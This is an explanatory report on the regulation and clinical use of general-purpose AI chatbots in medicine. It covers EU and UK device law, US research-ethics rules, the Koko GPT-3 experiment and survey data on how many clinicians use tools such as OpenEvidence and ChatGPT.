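Suppose a hospital builds a triage assistant on the model behind a general-purpose chatbot. It writes instructions for the model, connects it to patient records and tells nurses to use it to rank people arriving at the emergency department. By defining a medical purpose, the hospital has made a medical device, which Rule 11 of the EU Medical Device Regulation puts in at least class IIa.

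EU device law has an exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses only in-house. A hospital using this exemption would not need a CE mark or a notified body, but it would still have to meet the general safety and performance requirements, run a quality management system, and justify why no equivalent device on the market could meet its patients' needs. That last requirement would be difficult to meet for triage, because companies such as Infermedica already sell certified triage software.

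The AI Act would still cover the assistant if the exemption applied, because emergency triage is on the Annex III list. The hospital would be the provider under Article 25, and probably also under the Act's ordinary definition, which includes organisations that build a system for their own use. But providers of systems on this part of the list generally assess their own compliance. With the exemption, the assistant could therefore count as high-risk under the Act without any outside body having examined it.

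Most real cases fall between these two. A hospital that licenses a chatbot for letters has not created a triage device just because one nurse starts asking it which patients to see first. If managers write the practice into the department's procedures, the hospital comes much closer to setting a new purpose for the chatbot.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

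The hospital's triage assistant could fall under both dates because it is both a device and a listed use. If so, the earlier date would apply to it as an emergency triage system. The Omnibus did not postpone the Medical Device Regulation, so the hospital already has the duties of a device maker.

The law may change again before 2028. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Petrie-Flom Center reports that the Omnibus proposal also aimed to let notified bodies check device and AI Act requirements in one process. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, notes that stronger cybersecurity requirements in the proposed device rules would address some of the AI Act's concerns about resilience. These reforms would mainly reduce duplication for products that are already devices, and would not cover a chatbot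 whose developer makes no medical claim.

### Britain's 2023 position

In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), published a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the MHRA said that models meant only for general purposes are unlikely to be medical devices if their developers make no medical claims. It said a model is likely to be a medical device if someone develops, adapts or directs it toward a medical purpose, or if its developer claims it can serve one.

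This position appears to stand, since MHRA's account of the law in the 2026 workshop document uses the same test. The agency's recent guidance on ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and writes notes, is also consistent with it. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the guidance, under which some products are not regulated as devices if their makers intend them solely for tasks such as transcribing, summarising, drafting letters or suggesting codes for a clinician to review. MHRA advises users of these products to consider what they need for safe deployment, which leaves much of the checking to the buyer.

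Britain is also more lenient with software that qualifies as a medical device. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from older EU directives and lack Rule 11, so much medical software can remain in class I. NHS Pathways can therefore be a class I device in England, while symptom-triage software certified under the EU regulation may be in class IIb. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

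### What the AI Airlock workshop found

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators work through the problems of new products together. Its workshop on 5 February 2026 dealt only with products built on language models. Delegates from healthcare, industry, universities, regulators and patient groups discussed two real products.

TORTUS records consultations and turns them into clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a class I device. The delegates had to consider when such a product stops documenting a consultation and starts supporting a diagnosis. Numan's health coach, Nu, is a wellness product for the public, not a device, but the company planned to add personalised explanations of blood test results.

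The delegates found that certain words in a maker's description suggest a medical purpose, such as "diagnose", "screen", "prescribe" and "disorder". They also warned that single words are not enough, since the intended user and the person who makes the final decision matter too. Their examples show how small a change can move a product towards or across the boundary:

| Product feature or answer | What delegates thought |
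|---|---|
| Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day | Usually lifestyle advice, but possibly medical advice for patients taking obesity medication |
| "You may have this disease" | Does not suggest a medical device, because the user makes the decision |
| "You have this disease" | Likely to make the product a device |
| Telling a user that they are anaemic, or that they have low iron | Current rules do not make clear which counts as direct diagnosis |
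| Explaining a person's own blood test results | Approaches the boundary, because the product interprets individual medical data |

The distinction between "may have" and "have" is a weak basis for regulating language models. A model can produce either phrase in answer to the same question, and a frightened patient may respond to both in the same way. The distinction also fits poorly with MHRA's explanation of direct diagnosis, which helps determine a device's risk class. MHRA says that an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis if the device is used by the public. Cautious wording might therefore help a maker argue that its product is not a medical device, but if the product is one, the same wording might not keep it in a low risk class.

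The delegates thought makers should show that a product keeps to its intended purpose throughout its life, not just describe that purpose at the start. They suggested monitoring the model, its instructions and clinical outcomes together, and looking for unintended uses in sources such as customer reviews. They also wanted technical limits on what a product will answer. For products near the boundary, they proposed a published "Disqualification Statement" in which the maker explains why its product is not a device and how it prevents the product from gaining new medical functions. The MHRA could not enforce these statements because the products would fall outside device law.

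The delegates were also concerned that class I registration can look like a mark of quality. They wanted the MHRA to explain publicly that a device's class indicates the level of oversight and does not guarantee safety.

### The national commission's recommendations

The MHRA established an independent commission in September 2025 to review these rules. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its report on 10 September, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the commission's earlier research disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

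Two of the 44 recommendations are directly relevant to general-purpose models. HTN reports that the commission wants an updated definition of a medical device, to make clearer when software and AI products fall under regulation. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists a recommendation that MHRA consider a "function-based approach" to software and AI devices. This sounds like the approach the workshop delegates wanted, but because it covers only devices, it would apply to a general-purpose chatbot only if the new definition counted it as a device.

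Other recommendations apply after a product qualifies. Under one of them, new models would enter use under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation by performing safely, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. The commission also recommends continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers and a searchable public record of safety information. HTN adds that some products that makers now place in class I may need more oversight before use than self-registration.

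The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not change the legal definition, so the 2023 position still applies for now. At a conference in Boston later that month, British and American officials discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

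### Can a general-purpose tool meet device rules?

A wider definition of a medical device would help only if the products it brought in could comply with the rules for devices. One view is that a general-purpose model cannot, because its maker would have to show that it performs as intended, and nobody can test every question people might ask.

In 2023 the MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, pointed out that a company that builds a device on someone else's model may not have records of how the developer made it, and that those records may not exist. Engineers call such a component "software of unknown provenance". The MHRA acknowledged that complying with medical device rules may be difficult but insisted that products built on language models are not exempt.

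The opposing view is that a maker can start from a specific use and work out its risks. A hospital building a triage assistant would begin with the worst outcome, such as sending a heart attack patient back to the waiting room. It could then test the assistant on past cases with known outcomes, restrict it to the complaints it had tested and send uncertain cases to a nurse. Workshop delegates reasoned similarly about note-taking software, distinguishing mistakes in summarising a patient's allergies from other summarising errors. They wanted regulators to classify products by the risk of their outputs, not only by how the model works inside.

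This is convincing for a product with a limited task. The hospital only needs to show that the assistant can rank emergency patients safely, not that the model can safely answer every medical question. Missing documentation is still a problem, but testing the finished product can partly make up for it.

Working backward is harder for the developer of a chatbot that people can ask anything. The developer could begin with common and dangerous questions, such as those about chest pain, but would never cover every question. The delegates also pointed out that small error rates matter at this scale. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a million answers will include 1,000 dangerous ones.

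Partial testing would be better than none, but developers have commercial reasons to avoid it. The delegates noted that strict limits make a regulated tool less attractive, and that patients can use a general-purpose model without them. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would protect the market for regulated tools but leave patients who cannot easily see a doctor worse off. The commission's staged authorisation might be a less drastic option for a general-purpose chatbot, but under the current definition a developer that makes no medical claim has no reason to apply.

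## Why everyday use is not reviewed as research

The law on research ethics depends more on what the person using a product is trying to learn, while device law depends on what the maker says or shows the product is for. Under US law, a doctor who tries an unreviewed chatbot on a patient usually isn't running an experiment, because she is trying to help the patient, not to produce knowledge about chatbots. She therefore usually doesn't need the ethics committee approval that an experiment would normally require.

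### What the law counts as research

The Common Rule, the main set of US regulations on research with people, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge" (quoted in UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*). The US National Institutes of Health's guidance for its own staff, *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), explains that such knowledge applies beyond the institution running the project. A human subject is a living person with whom an investigator intervenes or interacts to get information, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses.

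The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?*. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also applies its version to research covered by an institution's assurance, a written commitment to follow the rules. In its guidance on quality improvement, HHS recommends asking, in order, whether a project is research, whether it involves human subjects, whether an exemption applies, and whether federal support or an assurance brings it under the rules. A private company with neither can therefore study its customers without Common Rule review, although other laws may apply.

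The focus on purpose goes back to HHS's *Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979 after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Researchers in that study withheld effective treatment from Black men to keep observing the disease. The commission wanted to protect patients from doctors who put gaining knowledge ahead of caring for them. It defined practice as interventions that are meant solely to help an individual patient and have "a reasonable expectation of success". It defined research as activity that tests a hypothesis and contributes to general knowledge. A treatment does not become research just because it is new or untested.

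An untested chatbot does not fit this definition of practice well, because nobody has measured how likely it is to succeed. But under the commission's definition, something that falls short of accepted practice is not automatically research.

### Four ways to try a chatbot

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about the 58-year-old man with pressure in his chest and follows its advice. She needs no ethics review because she has no hypothesis or protocol and wants only to treat him. But according to a 1993 federal handbook quoted in Bioethics Today's *"Innovative Treatment" vs Research*, treating one patient counts as research if the doctor clearly intends beforehand to publish a case study using systematic data that she would not ordinarily collect. With that plan, she could need review even if the advice and the man's risk from it were exactly the same.

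A hospital ward that adopts the chatbot for discharge letters and counts the minutes saved probably needs no review either. HHS does not regard a project as research if its only purposes are to improve care and to collect data for clinical, practical or administrative use. Planning to publish does not make it research. However, HHS's examples involve established practices, such as a procedure already known to reduce prescription errors. HHS warns that a project may be research if it introduces an untested clinical intervention partly to gather scientific evidence about how well it works.

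NIH is stricter with its own staff, who must submit a project for review or exemption if it involves practices that are neither consensus-based nor evidence-based. A ward that let a chatbot rank waiting patients would probably have to submit its project under that rule. Neither set of guidance prevents a ward from counting the chatbot's errors as well as the minutes it saves. Counting errors is ordinarily also quality improvement if the ward only wants to improve its own care.

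A company might show half its users one version of a chatbot and half another, then compare how many of them seek medical care. NIH lists such comparisons as research, but its guidance does not bind the company. The company could also argue that it only wants to improve its own product. Even if the experiment is research, the Common Rule does not apply unless the experiment has federal support or the company has given an assurance that it will follow the rule. University researchers might later analyse the results without ethics review. HHS does not count such an analysis as research on human subjects if the researchers did not collect the data themselves and cannot readily identify the users.

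A university trial that randomly assigns people with chest pain to a chatbot or a nurse's phone line is clearly research on human subjects. It needs ethics review if federal support or an assurance covers it. For low-risk studies, a single committee member may do the review in some cases, and the committee may waive consent under certain conditions.

*PeerPen* (2026), a study of AI writing help for people who answer posts in online mental-health communities, shows the precautions that can accompany ethics review. The researchers first checked the models' replies to posts from a suicide forum for harmful or misleading content. Participants gave informed consent, could skip any task, and received information about professional help afterwards.

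The doctor's use is the least systematic of the four and gets the least scrutiny. A trial would record how often the chatbot sent someone with a heart attack home, and its organisers could stop the trial if that happened too often. The doctor may record nothing beyond her usual notes, so no one else may ever find out about a wrong answer. This happens because the law considers a project's purpose before its risk. That makes some sense for one doctor and one patient, but thousands of doctors can each try the same chatbot and together expose more patients than any trial would. OpenEvidence, for example, spread among American doctors before anyone had studied it on a large scale.

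### FDA's separate rules for experiments

The FDA has its own definition of research, which applies to private companies whether or not they receive federal money. Marshall University quotes it as any experiment that involves a "test article", such as a medical device, and one or more human subjects. The definition does not require the experiment to aim for generalizable knowledge.

A study of whether an investigational device is safe or effective generally needs approval from an ethics committee. If the device poses a significant risk, the FDA must also approve an investigational device exemption before the study begins. The exemption permits the use of an unapproved device in a study, subject to conditions.

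A doctor who consults a chatbot about one patient would normally fall outside the research rules. Pitt Law's *Medicine vs Clinical Research* explains that the FDA separates treatment a doctor chooses for a patient's benefit from treatment a study protocol assigns.

If a company's chatbot is a medical device, an experiment comparing two versions of its chest-pain advice would probably need ethics review. But if the company can use a disclaimer to maintain that the chatbot has no medical purpose, the FDA's rules on device research do not apply, and both the product and the experiments on its users can stay outside the agency's oversight.

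### The Koko experiment

Koko is a mental-health service on which people describe a problem and other users, who are not therapists, reply. In October 2022 it let these helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*. Helpers could edit, send or reject each draft. Koko ended the test after a few days because it "felt kind of sterile", co-founder Rob Morris said.

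Morris described the test on Twitter in January 2023. Koko had provided support to about 4,000 people, and the AI had helped with more than 30,000 messages, according to Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). Morris wrote that users rated these messages significantly higher than messages that people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half. But he said the approach failed once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

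These results are weak evidence that the AI helped anyone. Helpers chose whether to use the drafts, so the ratings may partly reflect which helpers used them and for which problems. High ratings also do not show that anyone's mental health improved. Morris said Koko had no plan to publish the study, so outsiders had little to check.

Many readers took the tweet to mean that Koko had hidden the AI from people in distress. Morris told Gizmodo that "people" meant himself and his team. He said Koko explained the bot when users joined, and AI-assisted replies carried the notice "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports that Morris also called the feature "opt-in", but the magazine found no sign that users had received an up-front alert about AI-written support. Vice noted that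 Koko's Discord page promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you".

Both accounts could be partly true, because a person could see the notice on a reply without having agreed to receive that kind of reply. The helpers clearly had a choice, but the people they were helping may not have. *The Belmont Report* divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. A notice on a message provides some information, but it does not explain the risks or let someone in distress decline in advance.

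Morris also argued that Koko did not need the consent that research requires. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports that he considered the standard user agreement enough. He told Vice that a university study of this kind would be exempt because it added no risk, involved no deception and collected no identifying information. According to Vice, he also cited the lack of any plan to publish.

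Some of these arguments are weak under the Common Rule. HHS states that a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it. An anonymous person can still be a human subject through interaction alone. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless behavioural experiments, but only with adults who agree in advance, and Popular Science reports that Koko often serves young people.

University researchers have tested similar tools under more formal conditions. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (2022), a University of Washington study, participants wrote replies to posts from people seeking support. Although the study was officially exempt, participants received a consent form, and the researchers did not send the replies to anyone in distress. *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language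 Model Interaction* (2023) describes a test on a live mental-health website with participants as young as 13. An ethics board approved that study, so ethics review would not necessarily have prevented Koko from running its own.

Gizmodo concluded that Koko neither needed nor received approval from an ethics board. Many critics objected on ethical grounds, whatever the law required. The psychologist John Grohol argued in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* (2023) that anyone using such technology with vulnerable people should follow the ethics of human research. Morris acknowledged that it was important to ask whether such work outside universities should go through ethics review, and Koko's clinical advisory board planned to discuss the question.

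### Should untested practice become research early?

A doctor who tries a chatbot on a patient is doing what ethicists call innovative practice. Earl defines this in *Innovative Practice, Clinical Research, and the Ethical Advancement of Medicine* as providing something new, untested or nonstandard during care instead of in a study. *The Belmont Report* recommended formal research on radical innovations "at an early stage" and made medical practice committees responsible for insisting on it. But the Common Rule does not make this recommendation a general duty for doctors.

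Innovative practice can harm the patient who receives it, and Earl warns that it can also let harmful or useless treatments spread without rigorous testing. He opens with the example of Paul Marik, a doctor who in 2016 gave a woman dying of sepsis large doses of vitamin C with two other drugs. She recovered, as did two more patients he treated. Large randomised trials of vitamin C for sepsis later did not confirm a benefit.

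Chatbot use could spread through a hospital in a similar way. A doctor may tell colleagues about the chatbot's impressive diagnosis of one patient but never learn that it wrongly reassured another, who went to a different hospital the next day. The doctor's experience could then make the chatbot seem safer than it is.

Defenders of innovative practice reply that waiting also has risks. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* argues that debates often focus on the risks of gaining knowledge and neglect the risks of remaining ignorant. *A Multidisciplinary Model for the Governance of Clinical Innovation* lists anaesthesia, coronary bypass surgery and the use of thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy among doctors' innovations. These examples show that innovation can bring benefits or disasters, but not which is more common.

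Agich, a bioethicist, criticises the Belmont commission for assuming that formal research is usually feasible early on. The objection is serious for a new operation, which surgeons may still be changing from one patient to the next. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because a hospital can test one on hundreds of past cases before using it with patients. Frequent model updates do make a long trial harder, since the tested version may be out of date when the results arrive.

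Other critics object to the line between research and practice itself. *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics* (Beauchamp and Saghai, 2012) traces the sharp separation to the Belmont commission. That separation is hard to maintain in a learning health system, which routinely uses information from patient care to improve later care. According to *Learning health care systems*, patients can face risks in quality improvement projects without the protections research participants get, while some research that is no riskier than ordinary care undergoes strict review. *Gathering speed and countering tensions in the rapid learning health system* adds that applying only research ethics to such work can weaken the duty to improve care.

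This criticism does not imply that chatbots need less scrutiny. A review system based on risk would probably be less strict with a low-risk university survey and stricter with a ward that uses a chatbot to rank emergency patients. *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* proposes separate committees for quality improvement, which would weigh the risk to participants against the duty to improve care. Such a committee could let the ward use a chatbot for letters after a brief check but require evidence before allowing the chatbot to rank patients.

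A committee could not practically review every question a doctor types, but it could assess a recurring task once and again after major changes. Someone would still have to tell the committee about the task. A ward project usually has a manager who could do that, but a doctor who consults a chatbot between appointments may not think of it as a project.

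## How many clinicians use AI chatbots, and for what

Doctors rarely have to tell anyone that they asked an AI tool about a patient, so there is no complete record of how often it happens. The largest count so far comes from a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, published in the medical journal *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. It covers the clinical AI tool OpenEvidence but not ChatGPT or other general-purpose chatbots. Evidence on those comes mostly from surveys, some of them very small.

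### What the OpenEvidence records show

Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence roughly 271 million questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. The average active user went from asking 18 questions a month to nearly 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian report on the study. At that rate, users asked about 28 million questions in June 2026, or about two each per working day. From one month to the next, 90% of users returned.

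Physicians made up 556,200 of the clinicians. The United States has roughly a million active physicians, so a little over half of them used OpenEvidence at some point in those 30 months. Some published figures are higher, such as the one in the headline of Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). Another is the company's estimate that 40% of US doctors use the tool daily, repeated in O'Reilly's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026). If physicians were about 60% of users in June 2026, as they were over the whole period, some 420,000 of them used it that month. Nearly all of them would have had to use it every day for the company's estimate to be right.

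Doctors within ten years of graduation used it most, about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would suggest. Use was also high among cancer specialists, internists and family doctors, and low in fields such as orthopaedics and radiology.

To find out what clinicians were asking, the researchers had a language model sort questions by purpose and topic. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Gesund.at, which puts the number of sorted questions at 38.8 million, gives these shares for physicians:

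- treatment and management, 33.1%;
- information about drugs, 14.1%;
- diagnosis, 13.9%.

These shares depend on how the categories are defined. A question about the right dose for a patient with kidney failure could count as treatment or as drug information. In May, while still analyzing a smaller set of 90 million questions, Jena had put the share of clinical decisions at about 60%. Either way, doctors ask about treatment much more often than diagnosis. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, points out that most published tests of these tools concern diagnosis or exam questions, so researchers have tested the most common use least.

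Between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their own specialty, depending on the specialty. This could be a safety problem, because doctors are less likely to spot a wrong answer about an unfamiliar subject. The highest share was in emergency medicine, but it probably overstates how often those doctors asked about things they did not know well, because they treat problems from every other field. A question about chest pain, for example, might be classified as cardiology even though emergency doctors see patients with chest pain every day.

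The records do not show whether the answers were right, whether doctors followed them or whether patients did better. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses its journals to the company. These ties are a reason for caution about the study's interpretation of the figures, but they matter less for the basic counts, which only the company's own records could supply.

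### How OpenEvidence differs from a general chatbot

To sign up for OpenEvidence, users need the identification number that the US government issues to licensed providers. The core product is free, and advertising from drug and device companies pays for it. When a doctor asks a question, the software searches medical sources and uses a language model to write an answer with references from the results. The sources include journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which OpenEvidence uses under agreements with their publishers.

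A doctor can open and check those references, which is harder with a chatbot that answers only from its training. But the editorial accompanying the *JAMA* study warned that a reference does not guarantee that the tool has read the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

In *OpenEvidence*, a review by librarians, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) quote the company's description of its product as an AI copilot that helps doctors "make high-stakes decisions at ...", but report that its chief executive calls it a search engine. The difference could affect the product's status under device law.

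OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026, according to Gesund.at. Doctors in Germany and Austria can no longer use it, so some may rely more on general-purpose chatbots.

### American surveys

The most complete American survey covers a single hospital. For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (2026), Bagla, Hanna and colleagues emailed all 70 hospitalists (clinicians who look after patients admitted to hospital) at a large teaching hospital in August 2025. The hospital had not endorsed any AI tool for them. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical work: 28 chose OpenEvidence, four chose ChatGPT, one chose Google Gemini, one chose Microsoft Copilot, and two chose another medical product.

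The response rate was 77%, so the missing replies could not change the overall picture much. The true share of AI users would be 51% if none of the 16 people who did not answer used AI, and 74% if all of them did. The figure for general-purpose chatbots is less certain. The form allowed only one answer about platforms, so a doctor who used OpenEvidence for drug questions and ChatGPT for letters could not report both. The count of six general-purpose chatbot users among the 54 respondents is therefore a minimum.

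OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians in a Stanford-Harvard study, who could choose their own tools, used OpenEvidence more than all other outside chatbots combined. The company has an obvious interest in publicising this result, but the result is consistent with the hospital survey.

The best-known national figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. The association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 and asked which of 17 uses of AI they "currently incorporate" into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered that question, 72% chose at least one use, and another 9% were unsure which uses their practice offered. The association added the two groups and reported that 81% used AI or were aware of it in their practice.

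The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, left out the part about awareness and reported that 81% of physicians use AI, more than double the 38% of 2023. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* reports the 72% instead, slightly less than double the 2023 figure. Even that comparison is rough, because the association had added uses to its list since the earlier surveys.

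Neither percentage measures chatbot use. The survey question asked about tasks rather than products, so a doctor whose hospital had bought software to write visit notes counted the same as one who pasted a patient's symptoms into ChatGPT. The report also omits the response rate and how the association recruited its physicians. Doctors who care about AI may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the figures.

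An Arizona survey asked about chatbots directly but had a much more serious problem with nonresponse. For *Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians*, Pungitore and Mosier (2026) sent one email to about 2,000 medical students, doctors and other clinicians in Tucson. Forty-four (about 2.2%) completed the survey, and 43 of them said they had used AI for at least one work task in the previous six months.

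That 98% is a very poor estimate for the whole group, because only 44 of the 2,000 replied and people interested in AI were probably the most likely to do so. If none of the others used AI, the true share would be about 2%, which is implausibly low but can't be ruled out from the survey. The 98% also includes tools such as Grammarly and tasks such as writing emails. When Pungitore and Mosier asked about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar tools, 28 of the 44 said they had used one. Microsoft Copilot was a separate category with 18 users, so the total for general-purpose chatbots may be higher.

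### Surveys in Britain and Sweden

British surveys give a better idea of how many doctors use general-purpose chatbots, although they cover only general practitioners (GPs). In a February 2024 survey of 1,006 GPs, 20% said they had used ChatGPT, Bing AI, Google's Bard or a similar tool in their clinical practice, according to BMJ Group's *Doctors and medical trainees need to be fully informed*.

A follow-up in January 2025, *General Practitioners' Experiences with Generative Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, found that 25% of 1,005 GPs were using generative AI. Lead researcher Charlotte Blease said that AI had gone "from taboo to tool" in twelve months (Uppsala University, *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice*, 2025), although the share had risen by only about five percentage points.

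Both surveys drew on members of Doctors.net.uk, an online service for doctors, and had a target of about 1,000 replies. Meeting that target would still leave little known about the doctors who never answered. Members of an online service may also be more comfortable with new software than other GPs.

*Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, from the Royal College of General Practitioners, describes a larger survey, which more than 2,100 GPs answered. Thirteen per cent used AI tools that their practice provided, 11% used tools they had found themselves, such as ChatGPT, and 4% used both. About 15% therefore used at least one tool that their practice had not provided. Some of those tools may have been specialised medical products, but the college gave ChatGPT as its example.

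The surveys suggest between one in seven and one in four British GPs were using general-purpose chatbots or similar tools at work. The upper figure dates from early 2025, and use was rising, so the share is probably higher now.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 physicians on a polling company's panel, who each received about $148. The response rate was 64%. The survey included only physicians who already used AI at work, so it cannot show what share of Swedish physicians use it.

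The physicians answered between December 2023 and January 2024, and the questions did not mention unapproved tools. The researchers were surprised that respondents mostly described using ChatGPT through personal accounts and on their own devices. Because the physicians brought this up themselves, their answers are good evidence of the practice and the reasons for it.

Petersson and colleagues regard clinical use of ChatGPT as unauthorised under EU medical device law because the chatbot has no CE mark. However, a doctor's use does not by itself make a chatbot a medical device.

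### Why the headline figures differ

A survey can produce almost any headline about doctors and AI, depending on what counts as use:

| What counted as use | Share of respondents | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed use of AI, or being unsure what the practice offers | 81% of US physicians | American Medical Association |
| Any listed use of AI | 72% of US physicians | American Medical Association |
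| AI to assist with diagnosis | 17% of US physicians | American Medical Association |
| Any AI tool at work | 28% of UK GPs | Royal College of General Practitioners |
| A tool the GP found independently | 15% of UK GPs | Royal College of General Practitioners |
| Generative AI in clinical practice | 25% of UK GPs | January 2025 online survey |
| Generative AI to suggest possible diagnoses | About 7% of UK GPs | January 2025 online survey |

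Of the 25% of responding GPs who used generative AI, 27% used it to suggest possible diagnoses, which is about 7% of all respondents. About 6% of all respondents used it for treatment options and 9% to write notes after appointments. A reader could easily mistake the 25% for the share of GPs who use AI to suggest diagnoses.

The number of users also depends on the period a survey question covers. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 counts as a user if the question covers any past use, but not if it covers only the past month. These counts also don't measure how often people use AI. Most of the hospitalists who used AI did so in fewer than a quarter of their clinical encounters. In the American Medical Association's survey, more than three-quarters of physicians used AI at least once a week, but that question was about use outside work.

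### What doctors use AI for

Paperwork and looking things up are the most common uses in most surveys. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to summarise patients' charts. More than 60% of the Arizona respondents used AI for emails, letters or reports.

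Doctors also often use AI for clinical judgement, particularly if they spend most of their time with patients. Of the 36 hospitalists who used AI, 31 used it to list possible diagnoses and 31 to choose between treatments or tests, but only 16 used it to write material for patients. This group mainly used OpenEvidence, so its habits may not match those of doctors who use ChatGPT. The Arizona survey covered tools and tasks in separate questions, so it cannot show which tool a doctor used for a diagnosis.

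In their answers, the Swedish physicians described using unapproved tools, mainly ChatGPT, as they would a colleague, for a second opinion on things like a rare disease or a list of possible diagnoses. They also used them for documentation, messages to patients and keeping up with research, and some used them out of curiosity about the technology.

### Why they turn to these tools

Lack of time is a common reason clinicians use chatbots. Electronic records have made patients' files so long that "every chart is now the same size as 'Moby Dick'", the family physician Joel Gordon said at a conference, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations*. An emergency doctor may have only a few minutes to read one. Among British GPs who used generative AI for clinical tasks, 71% said that it reduced their workload, but nobody measured whether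 it saved them time.

Other doctors use chatbots because they want someone to consult. The New York Times reports that OpenEvidence is popular with doctors in small practices, especially in rural areas. One of them, Ben Long of Corinth, Mississippi, began by asking it factual questions and now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner". Doctors at large hospitals can often ask a specialist colleague instead.

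Many of the Swedish physicians said they used ChatGPT to make up for gaps in official systems and to find knowledge that was hard to get through the usual channels. An interviewee in Healthcare Brew (2026) described unapproved technology as "an unmet need", which he blamed on years of tight technology budgets. In Britain, the Royal College of General Practitioners found that practices in deprived areas were less likely to provide AI tools, so GPs there who want AI may have to find their own.

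Doctors who do not use AI give more varied reasons. Of the 18 hospitalists who avoided it, 14 preferred other resources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. Seven worried about accuracy, and seven said the hospital had not endorsed an AI tool or built one into its records system. British GPs also worry about who would be responsible if a tool failed, according to the Nuffield Trust's *AI*.

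Employers have often left doctors to learn to use AI on their own. In the January 2025 survey, 85% of British GPs said their employer had not encouraged them to use generative AI, and 95% said they had received no formal training in it. American doctors seem to have had somewhat more help. 73% told the American Medical Association that they had received at least some training, most often from their employer, though only 11% of that group described it as "a lot".

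## Off-label use of AI models and liability for errors

A doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot how to treat a patient is using it for something its maker has probably not tested and no regulator has approved. Doctors do something similar when they prescribe a drug off-label, meaning for a use its official label does not cover. This comparison led to the phrase "off-label use of a model", which means use for a purpose the maker has not stated, tested or had approved. But an off-label drug comes with information and controls that a chatbot lacks.

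### How off-label prescribing works

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and the company may promote it only for those. Doctors may still prescribe it for other uses. Lopez-Martinez (2024) explains in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* that a prescription can be off-label because of the condition, the patient's age group or the dose. For example, the FDA has approved prazosin for high blood pressure, but doctors also prescribe it for nightmares caused by post-traumatic stress disorder. Up to a fifth of prescriptions are off-label.

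Some off-label drug uses have good evidence behind them, but the company may never apply for approval because the application would cost more than the extra sales would bring in, especially once a cheap generic is available. The law leaves it to doctors to judge whether an off-label use is appropriate, but it bars the company from promoting that use, and a company that does so can face penalties for fraud.

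### Comparing a chatbot with an off-label drug

| | Drug prescribed off-label | Chatbot asked for medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | At least one | None |
| Label | Approved uses, doses, contraindications and known side effects | Terms of use, a system card and sometimes a warning in the answer |
| Composition | The same from one packet to the next | Can change without notice, and answers vary even when it does not |
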